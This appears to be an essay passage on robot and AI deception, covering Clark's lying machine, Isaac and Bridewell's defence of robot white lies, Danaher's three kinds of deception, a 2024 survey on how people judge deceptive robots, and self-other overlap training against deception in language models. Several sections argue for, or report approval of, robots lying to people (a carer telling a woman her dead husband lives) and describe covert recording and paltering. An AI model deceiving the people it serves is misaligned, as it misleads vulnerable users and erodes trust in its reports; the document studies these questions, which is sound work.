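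Lying well in conversation can require a different kind of knowledge, about how people reason. *Mendacity and deception* (Clark, 2011) describes a "lying machine" that changes what its audience believes by constructing sophisms, arguments that seem sound but aren't. It exploits common ground, the shared understanding of context and conventions that lets people take each other's statements as sincere. In Clark's experiments, the machine's arguments deceived people. A fact-check might miss a sophism, because every premise can be true even when the conclusion doesn't follow.

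### White lies and standing norms

Isaac and Bridewell argued in a 2017 chapter, *White Lies and Silver Tongues*, and in an interview with Gizmodo that social robots should be able to deceive. People compliment a colleague's haircut or show interest in a team they don't care about, and this helps them get on with each other. A robot that could never do so would be a poor companion or teammate.

Isaac also gives a case with much higher stakes, in which a murderer orders a robot to tell him where his intended victim is. Unless the robot can lie, it can only stay silent. A lie could send him the wrong way and perhaps save a life.

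A rule against false statements would also fail to prevent much of the harm robots could do. In Ridley Scott's film *Alien*, as Bridewell points out, the robot Ash doesn't lie to the crew about their mission but withholds orders that treat them as expendable. Such a rule would also allow paltering. Isaac and Bridewell therefore care more about which norms a robot holds and what can override them. A robot that puts a resident's safety above politeness, and politeness above its maker's sales, will sometimes say something false, but not to sell her a subscription.

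Their case for norms is stronger than their case for white lies. Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* (2020) recounts another of their examples, in which a friend asks what you thought of his poem and you reply that he must have put a lot of work into it. If he did, you have been kind without saying anything false. A robot could often do the same. White lies also do more harm as a robot talks to more people. If it tells every patient that he looks better today, those who are recovering learn nothing from it.

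White lies do more harm when the robot telling them also reports suspected lies. A nurse who hears from the robot that a patient's story conflicts with his records needs to know that it isn't lying to spare someone's feelings. A designer could allow the robot some white lies about haircuts and none about medicines, but it would have to recognise which kind of conversation it was in. For example, a patient who asks "How am I looking?" may want a compliment or may be asking about a rash.

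In response to worries about lying robots, Bridewell argues that nobody forces us to believe what we hear. People weigh a claim by its source, context and content, whether it comes from a salesperson, a traffic app or a robot. This argument is reasonable for a car buyer but less reassuring for a resident with dementia, who may not remember what the robot told her yesterday.

The models that make lying possible can also make a robot more honest. Because the robot stores its own beliefs separately, a program could stop plain lies by checking each sentence against those beliefs before the robot speaks and blocking any that contradict them. To avoid paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, the robot would also have to predict what its listener will infer. Suppose it tells a nurse that the dispenser released a tablet at two o'clock. This is true, but the nurse may conclude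 that the resident swallowed the tablet. A robot that models the nurse's beliefs can detect this and add that nobody saw the resident take it.

### Deception by appearance

Danaher objects that Isaac and Bridewell consider only speech, although robots can also mislead people by how they look and move. He distinguishes three kinds of deception by what the misleading signal is about. In external state deception, the robot misrepresents something in the world, as when a diagnostic robot exaggerates an illness to sell treatment. In superficial state deception, the robot seems to have a capacity or feeling that it lacks. In hidden state deception, it conceals a capacity or feeling that it has, as when it turns its eyes away from someone while a hidden camera keeps recording them.

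Danaher thinks the same rules should apply to external state deception whether the deceiver is a robot or a person. He doubts that superficial state deception is usually deception. Nobody can observe another person's feelings directly, so we judge them by behaviour, and he argues that we should judge robots the same way. If a robot behaves affectionately in a consistent and sufficiently complete way, its affection isn't fake just because it is a machine. A robot with painted eyes would not meet this standard, because it would not follow us around the room or describe what we are wearing.

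But with a simple robot, we often have better evidence than its behaviour. If its program plays a groan whenever a load exceeds ten kilograms, an engineer can read the program and learn that the groan is a response to weight. Danaher's argument is more persuasive for complex systems whose behaviour is harder for their designers to explain.

He considers hidden state deception the most worrying kind, and calls it a betrayal when it comes from a companion. Friends and family owe each other loyalty because of what they have shared, and he argues that a robot that someone lives with and confides in can come to owe it too. Lie detection can itself involve hidden state deception, for example if a care-home robot chatted with residents while secretly measuring their pupils for signs of lying.

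The motive behind such a robot may belong to someone else. Danaher compares this with the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Roxane falls in love with Christian because of letters that Cyrano wrote for him. To explain why the robot is so friendly, a resident may need to attribute a goal to its manufacturer, and the robot may contain no record of that goal. A detector that looked only for ulterior motives in the speaker would miss the manufacturer's goal.

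People can also form harmful false beliefs that nobody intended. Carers sometimes give baby dolls to people with dementia for comfort, and some recipients come to believe the doll is a real baby and try to feed it. Some ethicists count such cases as deception because the person is misled, whether or not anyone meant to mislead them, and judge the cases by their effects. Someone who mistakes a robot pet for a living animal may feel less distressed, but she is worse off if her family visits less because the robot seems to keep her company.

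A robot that detects lies carries a similar risk. Even if no one lies about its abilities, staff who see it ask shrewd questions and remember who was in the room may assume that it understands people better than it does, and leave it to decide whom to believe.

### How people judge deceptive robots

*Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024) reports an experiment on what people think of such robots, a question that *White Lies and Silver Tongues* and Danaher's three kinds both leave open. In the experiment, 498 people each read one of three stories, written to match Danaher's three kinds. In the first, a robot carer tells an elderly woman called Maria that her dead husband is still alive. In the second, a robot housekeeper secretly records the guests in a rented home. In the third, a robot working in a shop expresses pain while moving a heavy object with a colleague.

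Participants rated their approval from −100 to +100 and the robot's deceptiveness from 0 to 100. They also said whether anyone else in the story had been deceptive.

| Story | Danaher's category | Average approval | Average deceptiveness | Participants who thought nobody else was deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about a dead husband | External state | +22.7 | 62.4 | 78.6% |
| Secret recording | Hidden state | −74.6 | 78.3 | 19.9% |
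| Expression of pain | Superficial state | −39.3 | 60.4 | 75.3% |

On average, people approved of the only robot that told an outright lie. When asked how they would justify the lie, most said it spared Maria's feelings or protected her from harm. This is roughly how Isaac and Bridewell expect a white lie to work, with kindness overriding truthfulness. But opinions varied widely, with a standard deviation of 59.4 on the approval scale.

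The secret recording got the lowest approval, as Danaher's account of betrayal would suggest. Most participants who read that story thought that somebody besides the robot had been deceptive, and 111 of the 161 named the owner or manager of the property. They were answering something like Danaher's question about Cyrano. Responses to the third story fit his view less well, because participants disapproved of the expression of pain and considered it about as deceptive as the lie to Maria, while he argues that such displays usually aren't deceptive.

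The three stories differ in motive as well as in the kind of deception. Maria's robot is trying to comfort her, while the housekeeper is spying on guests. A robot that lied to Maria to get her savings would presumably have received much lower approval, and one that hid a camera to notice if she fell might have received more. With only one story for each kind of deception, the experiment can't separate the effect of the kind of deception from that of the motive. Between 60% and 72% of participants in each group explicitly identified the behaviour the researchers had in mind, so some may have been judging something else.

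People may also hold robots to different standards from humans. Danaher cites experiments by Malle and colleagues in which people expected robots, more than humans, to choose the action with the best overall result. This expectation might make people more tolerant of a robot's helpful lies. But the experiments used dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, and Danaher doubts that the results apply to a companion robot that someone lives with.

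### Making self and other more alike

To prevent lying, a designer could change how a model represents people instead of which norms it follows. Self-other overlap training adjusts a language model so that its internal activity is more similar when it processes information about itself and about others. Researchers have measured less deception after this training. This is plausible, since a liar has to keep its own beliefs separate from the listener's, and the training might make that harder.

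If overlap training weakens the separation that Bridewell and Isaac wanted between a machine's own beliefs and other people's, it could make a model worse at detecting deception as well as less inclined to deceive. But the training might only lead a model to treat other people's interests more like its own, while still keeping track of what each person believes. The model would then lose a motive for lying but could still recognise lies.

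A test that measures only honesty can't distinguish these effects. In Hagendorff's story about the burglar, a model that no longer tends to mislead him will point to the room with the valuables. A model that no longer separates the information it has from what the burglar knows may point to the same room. Both would score as more honest, even though their answers would help the burglar.

Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by giving the model the hidden-chocolate test before and after the training. If it passed before and failed afterwards, the training would probably have damaged its ability to represent false beliefs.

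They would also need to test detection directly, for instance with Ben's lie and Carl's honest mistake about the key. A model that no longer distinguished itself from others might represent Carl as knowing where the key is, and so classify his mistake as a lie too.
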